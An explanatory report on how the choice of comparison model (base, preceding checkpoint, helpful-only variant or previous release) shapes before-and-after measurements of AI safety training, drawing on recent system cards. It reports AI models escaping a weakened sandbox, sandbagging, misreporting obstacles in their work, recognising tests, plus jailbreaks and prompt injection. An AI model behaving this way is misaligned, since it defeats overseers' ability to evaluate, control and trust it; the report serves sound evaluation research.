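# Choosing the comparison model for before-and-after reports on AI safety training

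## What are the possible comparison models, and what does each difference measure?

Large language models are the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train them in stages. Some of this training is meant to make the model safer, for example by teaching it to refuse requests for help with a weapon or by penalising deception. A training step of this kind is called a safety intervention. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports how the model performed on tests of ability and safety.

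To report what a safety intervention did, a developer measures the finished model and a comparison model in the same way, then subtracts the comparison model's result from the finished model's. The comparison model can be the model before any assistant training, the model just before the safety intervention, a special version with little or no safety training, or the company's previous product. Each difference measures something different, and the same finished model can look improved compared with one version and damaged compared with another.

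### From pretraining to release

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The result is the base model. It continues text fluently but hasn't been trained as an assistant, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style. Instruction training comes next, usually as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues where an assistant does what a user asks. Then comes reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In the textbook order, the developer then runs safety training and releases the result, the final model. Throughout this process, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training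 adjusts. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint or snapshot.

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to check that picture against a real case, but the Allen Institute for AI does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and checkpoints from every stage of training a family of open models. They pretrained their base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word pieces), then trained it on 100 billion tokens of more selective text, then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens chosen to teach it to handle long documents. They turned this base model into a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, by supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (the model learns to favour the better of two given answers), then reinforcement learning.

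Even the Olmo 3 base model doesn't fit the definition cleanly, because the team deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the second phase of pretraining. Olmo 3 also has no separate safety step. The team mixed safety examples into the rest of the training data. For the smaller Think model, with 7 billion parameters, they made up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples (4%) and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference prompts (6%). That model scored 65.8 on the team's safety tests after fine-tuning, 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. The larger gain came in the reinforcement learning stage, which used prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. A three-point gain is small and could have several causes, but it is a reason not to assume that safety behaviour changes only during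 safety training.

### Where each comparison model sits

The preceding checkpoint is the last one the developer saved before the safety intervention began. Applying the intervention and any later training to it produces the final model. How closely it precedes the intervention depends on how often the developer saves. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the institute that made Olmo 3, lists a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in supervised fine-tuning, every 500 in preference training and every 200 steps in reinforcement learning. Each stage starts from the last checkpoint of the previous stage, and this is what "line of descent" means. In Olmo 3, the safety examples enter at the first fine-tuning stage, so the checkpoint that precedes all of the post-training safety data is the base model, and comparing the final model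 with the preceding checkpoint is the same as comparing it with the base model.

A checkpoint's name doesn't reliably show which model it was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation between language models, had to establish the parentage of released checkpoints in seven model families. In one of them, InternLM2, a reader could take either of two published models for the base, but only internlm2-base-7b is the parent of the fine-tuned model. The other, internlm2-7b, had additional pretraining that the fine-tuned model never had, so subtracting internlm2-7b's score also subtracts the effect of that pretraining. A checkpoint can also have two parents. Ettinger and colleagues produced their fine-tuned Think checkpoint as a weighted average of two others, which they had trained at different learning rates.

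A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions, but with harmlessness training left out, reduced or removed. Developers use it to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The definition varies even within one company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a helpful-only version that "does not include any safeguards". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, describes "a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training". Comparing against a model with no safety training may give different results from comparing against one with reduced safety training.

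The helpful-only model may not be an earlier checkpoint of the final model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) points out that developers may train for several objectives at once, including refusal. In that case, no earlier checkpoint both follows instructions and is free of safety training, so the developer has to build a helpful-only model specially for the evaluation. The two models then share earlier checkpoints, but the final model isn't trained from the helpful-only one.

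Olmo 3 is a public example of models branching from a shared base, though the example doesn't involve a helpful-only model. One variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, came from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. Olmo 3 Think has the same base, but neither model descends from the other, so the difference between their scores does not measure the effect of any actual training step. How far a helpful-only model has diverged from the main line depends on how its developer made it.

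The final model is the checkpoint the developer releases. Users rarely use it without the filters and other controls that companies add, so a score for "the final model" may describe the weights alone or the whole product. Anthropic states in the Opus 5 card that its evaluations use the final snapshot with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. Anthropic ran the coding-agent and computer-use tests in the Opus 5.5 card without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

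The last option is the previous release, the developer's earlier product, which usually comes from a different training run with different data. Anthropic makes this comparison in its card for Claude Opus 4.8. Without safeguards, the model was somewhat more capable than Claude Opus 4.7 on most of the cybersecurity tests, and with safeguards the two performed comparably. This comparison helps a customer or regulator judge whether the new product brings new risk, but it is little help in measuring the effect of any single training step, because almost everything may have changed between the two products.

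### Two kinds of measurement

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best on a task through careful prompting, tools or further fine-tuning. An elicitation score is the result, such as the percentage of tasks the model completes. Testers use it to estimate the model's capability ceiling, the best performance it could reach if it tried and they elicited it well. A score may be low because the model lacks the ability, refuses the task or underperforms on purpose (sandbagging), or because the testers elicited it poorly. Bowen and colleagues treat even a test of a model without safety measures as an approximation of the worst case, because testers can't be certain they have drawn out everything the model can do.

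The interpretability tools below turn a language model's activations into something a person can use. An activation is a long list of numbers that the model computes at every layer for each word piece it reads. Each tool has to be fitted to some model's activations, so anyone comparing two checkpoints must also decide whether to reuse the tool or fit it again.

A probe is a small classifier. Researchers run the model on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, record the activations, and fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the label from the activations. The usual metric is accuracy on examples held out from the fitting. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, built such probes for six base models and their post-trained versions. He read the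 activations at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, and tested each probe on whole groups of held-out texts. One of his tasks was to tell German texts written by humans from those written by AI systems. Classifiers that only counted words and word pairs, with no access to a language model, also separated the two well.

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called elements, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*). Researchers then look at the texts that activate an element and give it a name, such as "refusal" or "false information". This naming stage is where the process becomes less reliable, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A metric could be how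 often the "refusal" element is active on a fixed set of prompts. Minder and colleagues used a closely related tool, the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once. It can therefore be used for model diffing, the study of what changed inside a model between two versions.

A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary English instead of a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer writes a short description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version, ‖h − ĥ‖². The paper's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing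 the average activation and 1 is perfect. Researchers get a metric by counting the descriptions that mention a given theme. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model had recognised a test in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

Those descriptions can be false, and according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of verifiably false claims about the input text does not fall as the tool is trained for longer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that all the abilities they tracked improved early in training, but some later declined even as reconstruction kept improving. A short final training phase that rewarded true claims did make the descriptions more accurate. A count of themes therefore depends on the tool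 and its training as well as the model, so counts from differently trained tools are hard to compare.

Test answers and internal measurements can change separately, which is the main reason to report both. Laubrock found two changes in models' answers that probes alone would not have revealed. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," probes decoded whether the statement was true with scores at or near the maximum in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed this. On the authorship task, post-training made the answers worse, lowering their sensitivity by 0.34 on average across model families. A sensitivity of 0 means that the answers do not separate the two kinds of text at all, and a negative value means that they order the two kinds backwards.

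### What each subtraction contains

B, H, P and F are the values of the same metric on the base model, the helpful-only model, the preceding checkpoint and the final model, respectively. The metric can be a test score or an interpretability result.

The base model, the preceding checkpoint and the final model lie on one line of descent, so the total change splits into two parts:

F − B = (P − B) + (F − P)

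The first part, P − B, measures the effect of all training between pretraining and the safety intervention, including instruction training, reinforcement learning, and any further practice at coding or tool use. The second part, F − P, measures the effect of the safety intervention plus any training that came after it. If the intervention was the last step before release, F − P is its effect on that metric. A developer who reports only F − B is reporting the sum of the two parts. Since they can have opposite signs, the sum can be close to zero, or have the opposite sign from F − P, even when safety training had a large effect.

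For three of his six base models, Laubrock had only the base and a final version, so he could report only the total change. The other three came with checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and in two of them he traced the change on the authorship task to supervised fine-tuning. Without those checkpoints, a reader might easily have attributed the change to the later preference training or reinforcement learning.

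Another problem with subtracting the base model's score is that a base model may not answer the test questions the way an assistant does. Laubrock read each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the two permitted words, such as "True" and "False". On the negated statements, two of the base models put only 18% and 25% of their probability on those two words combined, and the rest on other continuations. He required at least 30% for his main comparisons, and he gave each base model and its descendant the same plain prompt so that a difference in prompts would not affect the result. If a developer gives the base model a plain prompt and the final model a chat prompt, the difference between B and F will include the effect of the format change, and the formula will count it as an effect of training.

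For a helpful-only model on a side branch, the subtraction works out differently:

F − H = (F − P) − (H − P)

F − P is the change from the preceding checkpoint to the final model. H − P is the effect of whatever the developer did to turn that same checkpoint into the helpful-only model, and it is subtracted from F − P to give F − H. If making the helpful-only model involved extra instruction training that raised its score by 5 points, F − H is 5 points lower than F − P, even though the safety intervention did not cause that difference.

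The equation holds for any three numbers, but H − P measures the effect of making the helpful-only model only if that model was branched from the preceding checkpoint. If it was branched from an earlier one, H − P also reflects main-line training that the helpful-only model missed. If the developer instead made the helpful-only model by training the refusals out of the final model, F − H is the effect of that removal with the sign reversed. H − P is zero by definition only when the helpful-only model is the preceding checkpoint, and then F − H equals F − P.

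Unless the two products share an ancestor, the difference from the previous release cannot be split in a similar way. It combines the effects of new pretraining data, new methods and new safety training, which arithmetic on the scores cannot separate.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer runs safety training as the last step before release, and also makes a helpful-only model from the checkpoint from just before that training. The developer then scores all four models from 0 to 100 on a set of hazardous tasks, counting refusals as failures, and measures how accurately a probe on each model can tell hazardous requests from harmless ones. All the numbers are invented.

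| Metric | Base (B) | Helpful-only (H) | Preceding (P) | Final (F) | F − B | F − H | F − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-task score | 20 | 62 | 58 | 15 | −5 | −47 | −43 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | +0.14 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The safety intervention lowered the task score by 43 points, but the final model scores only 5 points below the base model because earlier training had raised the score by 38. Comparing the final model only with the base model therefore makes the safety training appear to have had almost no effect. The base model scored low because it was bad at the tasks or at taking tests, while the final model scores low for some other reason.

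That reason is refusal. The final model refuses 75% of the items and scores 60 on the remaining 25%, and a quarter of 60 is 15. If the preceding checkpoint refused nothing, and did equally well on the items that the final model answers and on those it refuses, the fall of 43 points divides up like this:

F − P = 0.25 × (60 − 58) − 0.75 × 58 = 0.5 − 43.5 = −43

Refusals lowered the score by 43.5 points, and the change in performance on answered items raised it by half a point. On this reading, the safety training left the ability intact and changed only the model's willingness to use it. A developer who wrote that the intervention "cut hazardous capability by 43 points" would be misdescribing the result. Anyone who got past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them, would find a model that performs at about 60.

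The inference depends on the answered items being a fair sample. The final model may answer the easy items and refuse the hard ones. If the preceding checkpoint scores 80 on the items that the final model answers, then the final model's 60 on those items is a loss of 20 points, and some ability has gone. Without assumptions about the refused items, the final model's results show only that its ability is between 15, if it would have failed all of them, and 90, if it would have passed all of them. To narrow that range, the developer needs item-by-item results or a version of the model that does not refuse.

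The probe's accuracy is 0.14 higher on the final model than on the base model, so a system card could truthfully report that the final model represents hazard more clearly than the base model does. Crediting the safety training for this gain would be a mistake, because accuracy had already reached 0.90 before that training started and then fell by 0.06. The final model's accuracy is higher than the base model's but lower than that of both the preceding checkpoint and the helpful-only model, and all of these measurements are correct.

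Comparing the final model with the helpful-only model gives the right direction for both changes but the wrong size. Making the helpful-only model raised the task score by 4 points and lowered probe accuracy by 0.02. F − H therefore shows a 47-point fall in the task score, when the intervention caused a 43-point fall, and a 0.04 fall in probe accuracy, when the intervention caused a 0.06 fall. The example was set up to keep these errors small, but a reader of a real system card that gives only H and F can't calculate them.

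## Which versions do developers' system cards compare today?

Recent system cards usually compare a new model with a previous release. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly compare alignment results, which concern whether a model deceives people or oversteps its instructions, with those of products they have already launched. Developers use helpful-only models in tests of dangerous capabilities. They also test earlier checkpoints, but often as a stand-in for the final model rather than for a before-and-after comparison.

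### Previous releases

Anthropic offers several lines of Claude at once, named Opus, Sonnet, Mythos and Fable, so there are several previous releases to compare a new model with. In May 2026 Anthropic compared the alignment of Opus 4.8 with that of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In June it described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In July it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, based on an automated behavioural audit that puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, now has the best score on that audit.

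Anthropic prefers to compare a new model with previous releases because of the decision the system card has to support. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risk, Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on all its models and uses each system card to explain how the new one changes the latest assessment. Comparing the new model with released models that the company has already judged acceptable suits that task.

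The policy's CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model, and concluded that Opus 5 fell short of the threshold. Two months later Anthropic concluded the same about Opus 5.5. That model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

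Reasoning from one release to the next is risky because modest differences add up. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, worries about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his post on the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2. He quotes an exercise in which teams worked on research scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement and agrees that the model is below the CB-2 threshold, but he isn't convinced that this method will catch the model that eventually crosses that threshold.

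A fixed standard helps here because it doesn't change with each release. The graders also scored the teams' reports for feasibility, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10. Mowshowitz's complaint is still partly valid, since he wants to know what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

The choice among previous releases can change the result completely. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain whatever a model does. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

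| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

Mythos 5.2 escaped about a seventh as often as Mythos 5.1, its predecessor in name. It escaped 0.2 percentage points less often than Opus 5.5, which came out after Mythos 5.1. That difference is about four scenarios in 1,800. If the scenarios are independent, chance could move the rate for either Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5 by about 0.8 points in each direction, so the comparison with Opus 5.5 is not evidence of progress. Whatever lowered the rate seems to have already affected Opus 5.5.

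The outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also included suspicions of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 21% could be due to a model identifying the leaky sandbox as a test.

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, which makes a cleaner comparison possible. Fable has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes to a small number of trusted partners. The difference between their scores on a matched test therefore measures the effect of the safeguards. Mythos is not a helpful-only model, because it shares Fable's safety training. Anthropic also measured the alignment of Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because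 they share a model.

Help Net Security reports that when one of Fable 5.2's classifiers blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead if the subject is cybersecurity, and Opus 5 does if it is biology. A score for Fable 5.2 as customers use it can therefore include answers from two other models. Anthropic disabled Opus 5.5's safeguards for a test of finding 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, in which Opus 5.5 found 81.3% and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. With the safeguards on, Opus 5.5 might have scored lower for reasons unrelated to skill.

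A developer who compares a new model with an old one also has to give both the same test. Anthropic updated its test suite on tracking and surveillance for the Sonnet 5 card to keep up with new kinds of misuse. For Opus 5.5, it broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Scores from the old version of a test can't be compared with scores from the new one, so the developer has to run the older model again on the new version.

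Results also depend on where the model is tested. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, the company's chat site, than through its programming interface. The chat site adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model reads before the user's message, and it includes safety instructions. If nothing else differed between the two tests, those safety instructions caused the gap, rather than any difference in training.

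### Anthropic's descriptions of "helpful-only"

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests of several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. It describes the helpful-only snapshots as models where "safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed".

"Removed" could mean that Anthropic left harmlessness training out when it made these models, or that it trained models to be harmless and then undid the training. In the second case, the helpful-only model may keep traces of what it learned in safety training. There are several helpful-only snapshots, which suggests a line of models developed alongside the main one. That fits the first reading somewhat better but isn't conclusive.

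The Opus 5 card of July dropped the word "training" and described the helpful-only model as a version without "any safeguards". That wording is harder to interpret, because Anthropic also uses "safeguards" for the classifiers that sit outside a model and block requests, so it could mean the released weights with those classifiers off. But the weights must be different, because Anthropic introduces the helpful-only version as one of several that exist "during training" and, in a test of influence operations, contrasts it with "the fully trained model", which refused the tasks. Anthropic does not say in either passage how much harmlessness training the helpful-only version received.

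In September, the phrase became "reduced safety training" in the Opus 5.5 card. "Reduced" implies that the model still had some of this training, so refusals could still lower its score on a capability test.

The September phrase comes from the summary of a single test, a simulated influence campaign, and may be a more careful description of the same procedure, so the wording alone doesn't show that Anthropic changed its method between February and September. But the uncertainty also affects comparisons between releases. On that test, Anthropic ranks the helpful-only Opus 5.5 above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1, which it also tested in a helpful-only version. If Anthropic left more safety training in one of these models than in another, the ranking partly reflects that difference.

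### The versions behind the Opus 5 card

By default, the Opus 5 system card reports results for the final snapshot with safeguards, but several of its results come from other versions. A reader who assumes the default applies throughout will misread those results.

Those versions are hard to locate in the training process. Anthropic writes that after pretraining, Opus 5 underwent "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make it an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character Anthropic wants the model to have. This description doesn't separate safety training from the rest of the assistant training, so a reader can't tell where a safety intervention began or which checkpoint preceded it.

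For catastrophic risks, Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The trend can show when a capability appeared if the tests and prompts stayed the same. It can isolate the effect of safety training only if one snapshot was taken just before that training and another just after.

In the interpretability section, "White-box analyses of model internals", Anthropic applied a natural language autoencoder to activations from an earlier snapshot of Opus 5. That snapshot was then trained further, so the resulting descriptions apply to the released model only to the extent that the remaining training left the relevant activations unchanged. Similar behaviour in the two snapshots wouldn't prove that it did, because answers and internal measurements can change separately, as Laubrock found using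 probes. Anthropic may have used an earlier snapshot because fitting the autoencoder takes time before a launch, but the result still describes one snapshot and doesn't directly measure change.

Anthropic's review of possible sandbagging covered 500 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from the helpful-only model, 200 from the final model and 150 from a near-final one. This mix makes sense for checking the capability results, because if those results rest partly on helpful-only scores, Anthropic needs to know whether the helpful-only model was holding back.

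The mix is much weaker evidence about the released model, which supplied fewer than a quarter of the 850 transcripts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer found signs of sandbagging in 8 of the released model's transcripts and in none of the others. The rate would be 4% for the released model but 0.9% for all the transcripts combined.

A review that found no cases would still leave more doubt about the final model than about the mixture, because only 200 of the 850 transcripts came from the final model. If there are no cases in n independent transcripts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, which is about 0.35% for the mixture and 1.5% for the final model. Both limits assume that the reviewer would have recognised every case.

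Anthropic had used a similar design for Opus 4.6, according to the company's description quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or any sign that the model had considered these. Anthropic called the evaluation "lightweight". A review like this would allow a real comparison if it gave separate rates for each version and the versions had attempted the same tasks.

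The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, worked with a different mismatch. It tested a pre-release checkpoint of Opus 5 and compared it with the release checkpoints of other models. Outside testers who want to report before a launch can hardly avoid this, because the final model may not exist yet. If E is the score of the early checkpoint, F the score of the released Opus 5, and R the score of another released model, then

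E − R = (F − R) − (F − E)

The institute's comparison gives E − R, but a customer choosing between two products wants F − R. The two differ by F − E, the effect of Opus 5's remaining training. The institute's result therefore understates how well the released model compares with its rivals if that training reduced a harmful behaviour, and overstates it if the training increased the behaviour.

### OpenAI from o1 to GPT-6.2

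OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, reports separate "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" scores for several tests of dangerous capability. On long biology questions, for example, the post-mitigation model refused where the pre-mitigation model answered. Bowen and colleagues later urged all AI companies to report this kind of pair. OpenAI's labels describe the state of the safety measures but don't establish whether the pre-mitigation model was an ancestor of the post-mitigation one or a separate branch.

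The same card also started an argument about checkpoints. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests and external red-teaming (attacks by outside testers) on a near-final checkpoint, and ran other safety tests on the version it released on 5 December. It disclosed this in the card, explaining that the two had the same base model and that the later training had improved how the model followed formats and instructions. It judged that the earlier results still applied. Mowshowitz objected in a post called *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*.

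The objection has some merit, because a model that follows instructions better may complete more steps of a long task and so score higher on a dangerous-capability test. But he could make the objection only because OpenAI had named the checkpoint used for each group of results.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares Astra with a previous release, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI credits alignment improvements ranging from what goes into the pretraining data to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning.

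An intervention that begins in the pretraining data has no usable preceding checkpoint, because the only version that comes before all of it is a network with no language ability. Astra's base model would already contain part of the alignment work, so comparing it with the final model would miss that part. A developer could isolate that part by pretraining a second model on the old data mixture, but this would be expensive at this scale.

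Even the previous release can change after its launch. OpenAI warns that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it first published. It also tells readers not to compare the new results directly with scores in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Putting older models in the same table as the new one is better than comparing across cards, but readers also need a version or date to know which model "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to in a given table.

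Some of the tests favour the newer model by design. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. It also used attacking models to write a fixed set of jailbreaks designed to get past earlier GPT models, and it says that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set are expected. The effect can be large. Suppose that models A and B each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If a tester keeps only the prompts on which A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although the two are equally safe.

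OpenAI took half of the fixed jailbreaks from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data. This tests whether Astra resists attacks unlike those it trained on, but the older models are still at a disadvantage if the held-out attacker also targeted them. OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns are more informative, because these attackers can respond to the model they are attacking. Astra also improved on earlier models in those tests. OpenAI reports that robustness to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

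Two results can also come from the same model at different settings. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, to reflect the vast majority of use, and capability evaluations at maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound. Both choices are sensible for their purpose, but readers can't assume that the safety scores hold at the setting used to measure capability.

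Cards also change after publication. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark because of a misconfigured evaluation. The same day, it noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone who quotes Astra's alignment scores as the "before" for a later model should say which version of the tests they come from.

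GPT-6.2 arrived in November. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow. His argument depends on how much a model's behaviour improves when it is aware of being tested. Similar scores could hide a decline in ordinary use if awareness improves behaviour a great deal, but not if it makes little difference. Comparing two final scores can't show how large the effect is.

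The capability results use a different comparison model for GPT-6.2 Sol than the alignment highlight, which compares it with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports results on GDPval v2, the company's internal test of long professional projects. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 percentage points over GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol gained 5.3 points over GPT-6.1 Sol. Because GPT-6.2 Sol's capability gain and level alignment score are relative to different models, they don't together show that it became more capable while its alignment stayed level.

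According to the November card, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it observed regressions in jailbreak resistance. If it did this by further training, the version with the regressions is the preceding checkpoint, or close to it. Testing that version and the adjusted one on the same jailbreaks would be a more useful comparison, because it would measure the effect of a single safety intervention.

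### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind also used a previous release for comparison in its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, reporting content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A change is hard to judge without the two rates behind it, because a drop of one percentage point in unsafe answers would halve a rate of 2% but reduce a rate of 40% only slightly.

In its August 2025 card for Grok 4, xAI compared the model's scores on several biology tests with those of human experts. Although a human baseline doesn't show what training did to the model, it can be more useful than an older model for judging whether a capability is dangerous, because it doesn't shift with each release.

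### The comparisons side by side

In the table's last column, "earlier product" means only that the comparison model was released earlier. The two models may or may not share a base model.

| Developer | Card | Date | Evaluation | Version tested | Compared with | Is the relation stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | Dec 2024 | Dangerous capabilities | Near-final checkpoint | Pre-mitigation against post-mitigation | For near-final and released models: same base, further training |
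| xAI | Grok 4 | Aug 2025 | Biology tests | Grok 4 | Human experts | Does not apply |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Content safety | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Earlier product |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Sandbagging review | Two partly trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only one | Pooled sample | Partly trained snapshots: same training run |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Alignment | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview | Earlier products |
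| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Alignment | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Earlier product; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | July 2026 | Behavioural audit | Final snapshot with safeguards | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | An "upgrade" to Opus 4.8; the others are earlier products |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | July 2026 | Natural language autoencoder | Earlier snapshot | Stands in for the final model | Yes: same model, earlier in training |
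| Anthropic | Opus 5 | July 2026 | Sandbagging review | 500 helpful-only, 200 final and 150 near-final transcripts | Pooled sample | In part: helpful-only is a version "during training" |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute tests | Pre-release checkpoint | Release checkpoints of other models | Yes, as pre-release against release |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Content safety and jailbreaks | Astra, mostly without system-level safeguards | Mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly a later version of it | Earlier product |
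| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | Sept 2026 | Influence campaign | Helpful-only variant with reduced safety training | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | An "upgrade" to Opus 5; Mythos 5.1 is an earlier product |
| Anthropic | Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Nov 2026 | Sandbox escapes | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 | Earlier products |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Nov 2026 | Alignment | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier product |

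## How does a helpful-only model change what a capability test shows?

Most capability tests give no marks for a refusal, just as they give none for a wrong answer. A final model's score is therefore the product of two quantities:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on attempted tasks

The share of tasks a model attempts reflects its willingness to help, and its success rate on those tasks reflects its ability. The final model in the earlier invented example scored 15 because it attempted a quarter of the tasks and succeeded at 60% of those.

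A helpful-only model attempts nearly everything, so its score is close to a plain success rate over the whole test. The developer can then estimate ability from the helpful-only model and willingness from the final model's refusal rate. This works only if the two models are about equally able, which depends on how the developer made the helpful-only one. This method also misses hidden underperformance. If a model answers every question but gets some wrong on purpose, there are no refusals to remove, and a helpful-only version may do just as badly.

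### Anthropic's influence-campaign test

Anthropic gives both halves of the picture for one test in the Opus 5 card. The test puts a model in a simulation of several social media platforms and tells it to run a political campaign lasting several weeks, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. The simulation bans accounts and limits how fast the model can act, as real platforms do. One scenario aims to depress turnout for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the hardest level, out of 32. All of these scores come from helpful-only versions:

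| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

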